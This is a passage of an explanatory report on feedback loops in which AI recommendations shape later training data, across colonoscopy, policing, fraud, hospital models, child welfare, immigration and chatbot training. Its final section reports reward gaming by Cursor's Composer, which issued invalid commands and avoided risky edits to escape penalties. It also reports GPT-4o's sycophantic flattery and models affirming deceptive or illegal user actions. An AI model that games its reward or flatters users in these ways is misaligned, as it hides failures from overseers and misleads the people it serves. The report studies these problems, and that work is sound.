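A system that follows the majority has a worse effect, because caseworkers see "flag" on every shared-flat claim. At an adoption rate of 50%, the wrong recommendation already persists. After ten rounds with b = 0.05, more than half of the caseworkers would flag these claims unaided. The next model would then learn the same mistake even if everyone stopped copying the system's recommendations.

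The value of b is a guess. By the last block, participants in the faces experiment had closed about 75% of the gap between their original rate and the network's, while those in the dots experiment had taken on about 8% of the biased algorithm's error after 30 trials. Both groups made quick judgements about things that were hard to see. A caseworker who can look up the rule should shift their judgement less per claim, but may see thousands of claims between one model and the next.

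Recommendations may also influence people more in some directions than in others. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, asked 782 people over four experiments to choose character traits that fitted photographs of strangers. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes increased participants' own stereotyping, while those that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it but had less influence. The recommendations were on screen when people chose, so this is evidence about adoption, not lasting learning. If learning follows the same pattern, a system whose recommendations match its operators' prejudices would change their judgments more than one whose recommendations contradict them.

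Other theorists have built more detailed models of this loop. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), people repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts and with the output of an AI trained on the population's beliefs. The paper compares what they end up believing with what they would have believed without the AI. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) models human cognition, data quality and model capability together. In its simulation, growing reliance on AI can shift the system from mutual improvement to a poor state with little diversity. Like the equations above, these models show what could follow from certain assumptions. Measurements are scarce. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, found only seven in which people and system both adapted, and almost no tests of whether the loop improved their joint results over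 time.

### Losing skill

People can also change without adopting the system's opinions. They may get worse at a judgement they no longer practise, which researchers call *deskilling*. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. None of the studies below retrained the software on the doctors' findings, so they cover only the human half of the loop.

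In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Because the centres switched the software on or off according to the date, the researchers could compare colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

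The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, which suggests that the growths the doctors missed were mostly less serious.

With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A trial run only in the later months would have shown an improvement of about 3 points with AI, although detection had been higher before anyone used it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain the benefits reported in earlier randomised trials. A benefits office could likewise overestimate how much its system helps if it first measured its caseworkers' unaided judgement after they had used the system for years.

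However, the before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that workload or fatigue could explain the fall. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

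van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, proposed that doctors had shifted attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination. They called this "skill reallocation" and considered it unsafe only if hospitals let the ability to work without AI lapse. Another letter, printed alongside theirs, cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was on. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

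A prospective trial in Norway found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
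|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed reliably between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval also excludes a fall as large as the central estimate from Poland. The less experienced doctors are harder to judge because they had over a year of extra practice between the two phases, which could have hidden some loss, and several performed few colonoscopies in the last phase. The measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which may account for much of the Polish decline.

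Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if doctors search less carefully while AI is part of their routine and recover once it is gone. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues (2025), *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, fits this explanation less well. It examined 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre with AI in half of its rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, even though AI remained in use, and the doctors who had been best at finding adenomas improved. However, ordinary learning over the three years could have offset a modest loss.

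*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, reports that doctors in the rooms without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths, which would be a harm from using AI rather than a loss of skill. The study did not randomise patients, so the rooms with and without AI may have received different kinds of patients.

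AI might help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later independent work, but the study included only six doctors. The Polish evidence that AI erodes skill is too weak to establish that it does, but it is a reason to measure unaided performance.

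If operators did lose skill, the loop would be affected differently than if they learned the system's opinions. In the earlier illustration, the system is right in 80% of cases, adoption is 0.9, and operators make independent errors. If their unaided accuracy falls from 85% to 80%, overrides rise slightly, from 2.9% to 3.2% of cases. But the chance that an overridden recommendation was right rises from 41% to 50%, so an override no longer helps the office decide which answer to believe. Retraining would also not raise the model's accuracy above its initial 80%.

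## Where has the loop appeared in policing, hospitals and public agencies?

Police forces, hospitals and public agencies use many systems whose recommendations affect the records that a later version could learn from. Researchers have rarely followed such a system through retraining and measured what happened. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, some of which start from real records.

### Patrols find crime where they go

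Predictive policing software uses past incidents to suggest where to send patrols. Officers record the crimes they discover there, and those records go into the next forecast. The loop works through selection, because a crime that no officer sees and no resident reports never enters the data.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the process as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and each ball stands for a recorded crime, with its colour showing the district. Every day the software draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

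Suppose a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. B then has 52.4% of the crime (11/21) and should get that share of the patrols. But suppose B already has 60% of the balls, so in 1,000 days the officer visits B about 600 times and finds 66 crimes, and visits A about 400 times and finds 40. Each crime found adds a ball, so B gets 62% of the new balls, more than its share of the old ones, and its share of the patrols grows. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

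If each district starts with ten balls, and we ignore chance, B's share of the patrols would take billions of years to reach 90%. Discarding old records speeds this up, because each new record then changes the shares more. In the paper's simulations, each ball has a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, which imitates software that trains only on recent data.

If the two districts have the same crime rate, the software does not converge on an equal split of patrols. Starting from one ball for each district, every long-run split is equally likely, and early luck determines which one occurs. A split close to 90–10 is as likely as one close to 50–50.

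Residents' reports reduce the error because they reach the police wherever the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols in the example above, barely more than its correct share. The error grows with the difference between districts. With crime rates of 10% and 30%, the second district should get 75% of the patrols but gets 82%. Both calculations assume that residents report crime at its true rate.

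The urn model builds on work published in 2016 by Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which Lum summarises in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*. They ran an algorithm released by the makers of PredPol, a widely used policing product, on drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, recorded in 2010. For comparison, they used public health surveys to estimate where drug users lived. Recorded arrests were heavily concentrated in West Oakland and near International Boulevard, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). When Lum and Isaac added the crimes that extra patrols would discover, the forecasts moved further from estimated drug use and kept pointing to the same neighbourhoods for patrols.

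Ensign and colleagues reused these data to compare the area with the most recorded incidents, which had 609, with a randomly chosen area that had 7. Estimated drug use differed far less, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so the first area should have received 61% of the patrols. In the urn simulation, it eventually received all of them. The researchers also ran PredPol's own algorithm 300 times, each for a simulated year. The division of patrols varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right value.

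In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it does not forecast drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a fair objection to treating the Oakland figures as estimates for PredPol's customers, but the feedback mechanism still applies to any crime that police mostly discover themselves. Critics also said that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were crime reports too.

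Motherboard reported that Oakland's police turned down predictive policing, so no real patrols followed these forecasts. But PredPol's documented design feeds each day's incidents back into the software, so it retrains on data affected by its own forecasts. Neither simulation can measure how far this retraining shifted patrols in a real city.

To correct the loop, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the discovered crimes from places that police visit more often. After a discovery, the software draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball belongs to the other district. If B gets 60% of the patrols, the software keeps 40% of the crimes found there and 60% of those found in A. With 66 discoveries in B and 40 in A, it keeps about 26 and 24, so B supplies 52.4% of the new balls, exactly its share of the crime. The same holds for any other division of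 patrols. Keeping every discovery but giving it less weight the more often police visit the place wastes less data.

A city could apply this filter to its data without changing the forecasting software. In the simulations, PredPol's forecasts then fluctuated around the right shares. But the filter accounts only for how often officers visit a district, not for what they do there. If officers stop and search more people on each visit to B, they find more crime there, and the software overestimates B's crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may fail if discovered and reported crimes don't track the true rates.

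### Fraud alerts

A bank that investigates only the payments its system flags has the same problem. Suppose 100 payments are fraudulent, of which 60 were made abroad with stolen cards and 40 are small repeated charges. The system flags 50 of the first kind and 5 of the second, and investigators confirm them all. Stolen cards then make up 91% of the confirmed fraud but 60% of the real fraud, and the next model has only five examples of small repeated charges to learn from.

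The bank can make this worse by recording every unflagged payment as honest, because 35 fraudulent charges then become training examples of honest behaviour. The next model would be trained to let such charges through, whereas a model trained without those 35 records would merely have little data on them.

In fraud detection, customers' complaints serve the same purpose as residents' reports in policing. They probably correct the data well for stolen cards, less well for charges too small to notice, and hardly at all for fraud against a benefits office, where no customer is checking a statement. Ensign and colleagues compare hiring, lending and college admissions to policing, but they did not model fraud. The feedback loop in fraud detection is an inference from how investigators choose their work, and its size is unknown.

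### Forecasts that come true because care stops

In hospitals, the loop can also run through patient outcomes. Challen, Denny and colleagues warned in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) that a system might predict a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients, who would then receive palliative instead of curative treatment. Their deaths would reinforce the prediction. The paper presents this as a risk to expect from future systems, not as something doctors had observed.

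*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented example. A hospital offers ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 gives a 9% chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so doctors stop offering them ECMO, and the patients die. The next model, trained on data from 2020 to 2025, gives such patients no chance of survival. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't learn this from patients who never receive it.

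The second forecast is accurate because nobody in this group survives without the treatment. A hospital that checked the model's predictions against its own records would find nothing wrong. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows that a model can harm patients even if it performs well on standard measures after deployment.

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated the effect of updating a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, using 31,269 stays, about 10% of which ended in death. If the model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die and the simulated clinician adopted the prediction, the simulation changed the patient's record to a death. The paper's "trust level" is the share of predictions that clinicians adopt in place of their own judgement. When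 they adopted every prediction, the false-positive rate, meaning the share of survivors the model predicted would die, kept rising with each update.

A simplified calculation shows why. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would die and 900 would survive with normal care. The first model wrongly marks 20% of the survivors, or 180 people. If clinicians adopt every prediction, the hospital records these 180 as deaths and has 720 recorded survivors left. Developers then reset the model's cut-off so that it marks 20% of recorded survivors, which is 144 people. But the new cut-off also catches the 180, so the true false-positive rate is now 324 out of 900, or 36%. If f is the current rate and a is adoption, the next rate is

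f′ = 0.2 + 0.8 × a × f.

| Adoption rate | At the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 28% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 34% | 61% | 71% |
| 1 | 20% | 36% | 74% | 100% |

This assumes that developers use only the latest records and that the model always ranks patients in the same order. Adam and colleagues usually kept the older data too, which slowed the rise. They also found that the rise was considerably slower when clinicians trusted the model less.

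A common measure of accuracy, the *AUC*, did not reveal the problem. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who dies a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so it depends only on the order of the scores. In one of the simulations, the AUC stayed stable while the false-positive rate rose, because the order hardly changed and only the cut-off was in the wrong place.

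The hospital also faces a dilemma about whether to update its model. A model that the researchers updated every year did much better without feedback than one they trained only on the earliest data, but it did worse than that model when there was feedback.

These results describe a worst case, as the paper acknowledges. In the calculation above, full adoption would raise the hospital's death rate from 10% to 28% in one round, and the staff would surely notice. The simulation is more plausible if clinicians merely copy the model's diagnosis into the record. A label can then change without a patient dying, and the growing error could go unnoticed for longer. Copying produces the same training data as real deaths would, but the changed labels are false.

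Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, used the same hospital records, along with income and credit-risk data, to find out what speeds up the deterioration. They again mostly assumed that every false positive becomes a label. When the initial false-positive rate was 20%, a large neural network deteriorated much faster than a simple model because it could fit the wrong labels more closely. At 10%, model size made no clear difference.

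Frequent updates did little extra harm if developers kept their original data, but considerable harm if they discarded old records. Old labels were useful here because the rules had not changed, unlike in the benefits office.

In the 2022 paper's simulations, a model deteriorated less when people corrected some of its errors than when a stricter cut-off prevented a similar number. In one simulation, the model started with a 20% false-positive rate and half of its false positives became labels, as if people had caught the other half. In another, a stricter cut-off halved the false positives and all the remaining ones became labels. The first update therefore included roughly the same number of wrong labels in both. A stricter cut-off removes only borderline errors, while the simulated people also caught some that the model had made with high confidence. However, the simulation chose the corrected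 errors at random, and real clinicians may not catch the high-confidence ones.

### Warnings that look wrong because they work

A successful warning distorts the data in the opposite direction. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will soon have dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the prediction looks like a false alarm.

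Suppose 100 such patients each have a 60% risk without treatment. Doctors treat anyone whose forecast is above 50%, and treatment halves the risk, so 30 patients have the drop in blood pressure instead of 60. A developer who ignores the treatment concludes that the model predicts twice as many cases as occur, and retrains it to forecast 30%. Doctors then stop treating these patients, 60 of them have the drop, and the next model forecasts 60% again. The forecasts alternate between useful and dangerous, whereas the ECMO model keeps repeating its first mistake.

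Even if the hospital doesn't retrain its model, it could abandon one that works. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation that kept a published model unchanged and varied how often doctors acted on its warnings and how well the treatment worked. As both increased, the model's measured accuracy fell substantially.

Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked a hospital readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for more than four years. In the last year, actual readmissions may have begun to fall relative to predicted ones. Either better prevention of readmissions or a less accurate model could explain such a fall. Davis and colleagues also note that most clinical models at the time were static and needed only periodic updates. Many hospitals would therefore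 have had only the first half of the loop, with models changing the records but not yet learning from them.

Using one model can also affect the data used to train another. IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* summarises a simulation study from Mount Sinai. If a hospital uses a model to prevent sepsis, it also prevents some of the deaths sepsis would have caused. A team that later builds a model to predict death will train it on records already affected by the sepsis model, possibly without knowing that the hospital used one.

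The closest thing to a real-world measurement comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which has used a warning system called CHARTwatch on its medical wards since October 2020. Before deciding whether to retrain it, Colacci, Adam and colleagues followed 100 consecutive alerts by surveying clinicians and reviewing patients' charts (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, 2025). Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Their agreement was associated with what they did next. But an expected alert may have changed nothing, because the clinician was already worried about the patient.

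The researchers then simulated retraining with rates informed by these observations. In the scenario most like CHARTwatch, the model flags 70% of the patients who would otherwise die, and the alerts save 10% of those flagged. The alerts therefore prevent only 7 of every 100 deaths, so most labels stay the same. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, though the changes added up over time.

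This suggests that one retraining would do CHARTwatch little harm. However, the evidence covers only 100 alerts at one hospital, and although the influence on care was observed, the retraining was simulated. The AUC may also miss some harm, since it stayed stable in the 2020 simulation while false positives multiplied.

### A child-welfare score that predicts the agency's own decisions

The tool that scores calls to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts what happens after a call, rather than abuse itself. Its first version gave one score for the risk that the child would be placed in care within two years if the county investigated, and another for the risk of another call within two years if it didn't (Allegheny County DHS, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions*, 2018). The county later explained that repeat calls were less strongly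 linked to serious abuse and neglect (Allegheny County DHS, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019). Allegheny County DHS (2024) described the tool as estimating the probability that a judge will order the child's removal within two years.

Removing a child from home is a better sign of serious harm than a second phone call, and it requires a judge. But it is also a decision by the child-welfare system, and the county's own investigation helps bring it about. A high score can change the outcome by leading to an investigation, which may uncover grounds for removal that nobody would otherwise have found. Selection also affects the data, because the county learns much less about families it never visits. Copying doesn't directly affect the label, since the tool learns to predict removal, not the hotline worker's decision.

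The size of the effect depends on which families are in the training data. Suppose two groups of 1,000 families have the same risk, but the county investigates 60% of the first and 30% of the second. If one investigation in ten leads to a removal, there are 60 removals in the first group and 30 in the second, so a model trained on all 2,000 families would rate the first group twice as risky. A model trained only on investigated families would estimate a removal rate of 10% for both. Version 1's placement score, which estimated the risk if the county investigated, avoids this error, but it could still be wrong about families whom hotline workers had good reasons not to investigate.

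The county may have retrained the tool on data affected by its own recommendations, but this is only a suspicion. The county introduced Version 1 in August 2016 and Version 2 in December 2018, according to Allegheny County DHS (2019). Because outcomes are measured over two years, only calls from the first few months of the tool's use could have had complete outcomes by December 2018. Even if the county included those calls, they could have had little influence on Version 2. The two-year delay would not limit the tool's influence on the training data for a version built several years later.

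Allegheny County DHS stresses that workers use the score alongside other information. Its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that the label for the riskiest calls makes investigation the default but doesn't require it. From December 2016 to November 2018, workers and supervisors followed that default in 61% of cases. This rate doesn't measure how often the label changed a decision, but the many overrides mean that the score often didn't determine which families the county visited.

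The law also helps safeguard the data. Hotline workers have discretion only over what Pennsylvania calls general protective services referrals, such as neglect or truancy, as Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) explains. The county must investigate child protective services referrals, which made up 21% of all referrals in 2017. The score can't determine whether those families are investigated, and evaluators used them as a comparison group when they studied the tool's effects.

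### Immigration recommendations that are easier to accept than to reject

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases officials should consider and what action to take. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about it, including training materials for officials. These refer to recommendations on the EU Settlement Scheme, immigration bail conditions, and deportations. Officials have to give an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one.

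Privacy International describes its August 2025 complaint to the UK's data protection regulator in *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025). According to Computer Weekly, the complaint alleges that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The difference in effort between accepting and rejecting a recommendation makes this plausible, because a much smaller extra step reduced corrections in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

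The Home Office had given its own account of IPIC earlier, in response to a freedom of information request about the system's rules. In November 2024, the same regulator allowed the department to withhold some of those rules under an exemption for immigration controls (ICO, 2024). According to the decision, the Home Office said that IPIC applies business rules, "is not trained" and does no profiling. It added that staff can accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either.

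If that is correct, officials' decisions don't train IPIC, so it has no retraining loop like the one in the benefits office, even if officials accept every recommendation. Managers could still create a feedback loop manually, because they can refine the list of cases according to operational priorities. If they took a high acceptance rate as proof that a rule worked, they would keep rules that officials had merely found easier to accept. Nothing in the Home Office's account suggests that they do this.

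The recorded decisions would become a problem if the department ever used them to train a successor system. An unknown share of the acceptances would come from officials who wanted to avoid writing an explanation, and a developer would have no written reasons to help identify them.

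## How does the loop arise in language models trained on human approval?

The Home Office says that its officials' decisions don't train IPIC. Chatbot developers, by contrast, deliberately train on people's approval, because most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer to check against. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which scores each answer. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

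Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each choice as a noisy sign of a difference in quality:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

A's score minus B's score is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer A. If 40% of raters would choose A unaided, A's score is 0.41 below B's. Suppose the raters first see an AI assistant's verdict in favour of A, and their adoption rate is 0.5. The share who choose A rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%, so A's score is 0.85 above B's, and the reward model has learnt the assistant's preference from choices made entirely by people.

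The next stage can make this worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Unless the developers limit this shift, a small difference in score can eventually make A the usual answer. The chatbot then behaves like the benefits office's majority-following model, and an adoption rate just above 17% is enough to reverse which answer the training favours.

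### Raters who see a model's verdict

Developers give raters AI help because people can't reliably judge some outputs alone. A rater with a few minutes may be unable to tell whether a long technical answer is correct, and will then reward whatever looks correct. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured this problem at Google DeepMind by asking online workers whether 1,918 sentences from real responses by Gemini, the company's chatbot, were accurate. Working alone, the workers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote raised this to 80.6%. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, so a developer who refused its help would train on worse labels.

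The workers did better than the AI only on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, by 71.3% to 60.5%. Using their majority vote for those sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest gave 89.3%.

The researchers then showed different groups of workers different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 difficult sentences, workers who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted workers. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted workers, despite warnings that it might be wrong. Workers who saw only search results and quotations from web pages were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unassisted workers, so the evidence apparently didn't mislead them. Showing workers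 two opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt their accuracy.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who gets an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. These results only partly support this, since workers who saw the verdict still rejected it in some cases where it was wrong.

Combining the AI's confident ratings with those of evidence-assisted workers raised accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may be due to practice, because the assisted workers took part later than the unassisted ones and some could have done the task before. In a further round, practised workers reached 82.7% alone, and combining their unassisted ratings with the AI's confident ones reached 90.3%. Evidence no longer helped these workers significantly, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than no help.

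Jain and colleagues measured the accuracy of ratings but did not train a chatbot on them. What a chatbot would learn from them depends partly on whether it and the assistant make the same mistakes. If they do, the developer gets those mistakes back in the assistant's verdicts, recorded as human ratings. Quotations from web pages at least add information from outside the two models.

### Annotators who pass the work on

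Kolt and colleagues raise the possibility that a paid annotator might also ask a chatbot for the answer without telling the developer. The adoption rate for those labels is 1. The loop closes if the chatbot is the model being trained or a closely related one. Otherwise, the developer trains the model on another model's preferences.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) mentions that the guideline for the human annotators of its preference data contained sentences about using language models. The developers removed those sentences when they gave the same guideline to language models acting as judges. But a guideline that allows or forbids language models doesn't show how often annotators use them.

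Suggestions probably have the most influence when people have no firm preference to begin with. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people give many ratings without a firm preference. For 18.6% of prompts, removing annotators who gave inconsistent answers changed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed the swap in 91% of those trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. A real project would have recorded the choice before the swap, so missing it would not produce a wrong label. Missing it also does not prove that the choice was arbitrary,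 since people may forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked.

In a second experiment, more directly relevant to developers, Wu trained reward models on preference data after reversing a known share of the labels at random. Reversing 10% of the labels reduced the smaller reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The Bradley–Terry formula suggests why. If 80% of people prefer A and 30% of the labels are reversed at random, 62% of the labels still favour A. The difference in scores falls from 1.39 to 0.49, but A still ranks above B, and the usual accuracy measure counts only the ranking.

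The damage was much greater when the reversed labels were all on close pairs. At 30%, they nearly eliminated the difference in scores. People who copy an assistant on the comparisons they find hard would make errors on close pairs too, and those errors would consistently favour the same kinds of answer.

Using language models as judges avoids tired annotators, but the models often reverse their choices under pressure. When Wu pressed 13 models to abandon a choice they had just made, the median model did so 91% of the time.

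### Thumbs-up and kept code

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably *sycophantic*. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. In its first post on the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its community forum, the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up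 data at all was risky.

OpenAI's checks before release could easily have missed the problem. The company tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. Those users appeared to like it, but OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn such ratings, so the test was not independent. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

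OpenAI withdrew the update so quickly that the episode covers only one round of training, so we can't tell whether sycophancy would have kept growing. But the incentive doesn't seem unique to GPT-4o. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment published in *Science* in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or illegality. Users preferred the affirming responses.

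Programmers give a different sort of approval when they accept suggested code. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the makers of Cursor, a code editor, train on this signal. The editor suggests the next change, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

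0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so training encourages the model to make a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

Copying would undermine this rule. If programmers accepted 30% of suggestions without reading them, p would be at least 0.3 for even the worst suggestion, and the rule would not lead the model to withhold any suggestions. But the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer. They were evidently judging at least some of the suggestions, although an accepted suggestion can still contain an unnoticed bug.

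The definition of a rejection also affects what the model learns. An open-source imitation of this method, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who takes longer than that to read a long suggestion carefully could therefore train the model to treat the suggestion as a bad one.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can use people's responses to train a new version about every five hours. In a test on users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

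Training also produced two unwanted behaviours in Composer. The developers had been discarding examples in which it issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so it learnt to avoid a negative reward by issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. The developers then started counting these commands as failures. Composer also learnt to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed from their monitoring that it was editing less and changed the reward.

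Both habits changed which attempts users judged, because the model learnt to keep its likely failures from reaching them. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation. That is plausible when a trick produces an annoying stream of questions, but less so when it leaves a subtle bug in code that users keep.

### Actions that people approve

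Coding *agents*, which run commands and change files for a person, often ask for permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users of its coding agent gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. The 97% is an agreement rate, and most of the commands were probably harmless. The rejected plans suggest that users exercise judgement when they have a real choice, though someone can reject a safe plan because they want something else.

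A controlled experiment gives a better idea of how closely people read the prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These figures limit how strongly an approval can indicate that a command is safe. Even if testers approved every safe command, they would be only 1/0.864 = 1.16 times as likely to approve a safe command as a dangerous one. After 50 prompts the ratio falls to about 1.05, lower than the 1.08 in the earlier illustration with an adoption rate of 0.9.

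An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that people approved and allowed only 6 that people blocked. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with this check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and programmers might be more careful with files they would hate to lose.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether it trains its models on these approvals. If it doesn't, the prompts would give users largely nominal authority, but there would be no feedback loop. If a developer did train on such approvals, nearly everything the agent proposed would enter the data as a good example. Many actions would have no approval to record, since 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Treating those actions as approved would repeat the benefits office's mistake with unopened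 claims.

### Deferring to the model and being won over by it

The testers who clicked through the prompts would have approved almost anything. If they approved every output, all outputs would get the same reward, which would provide no basis for changing the model.

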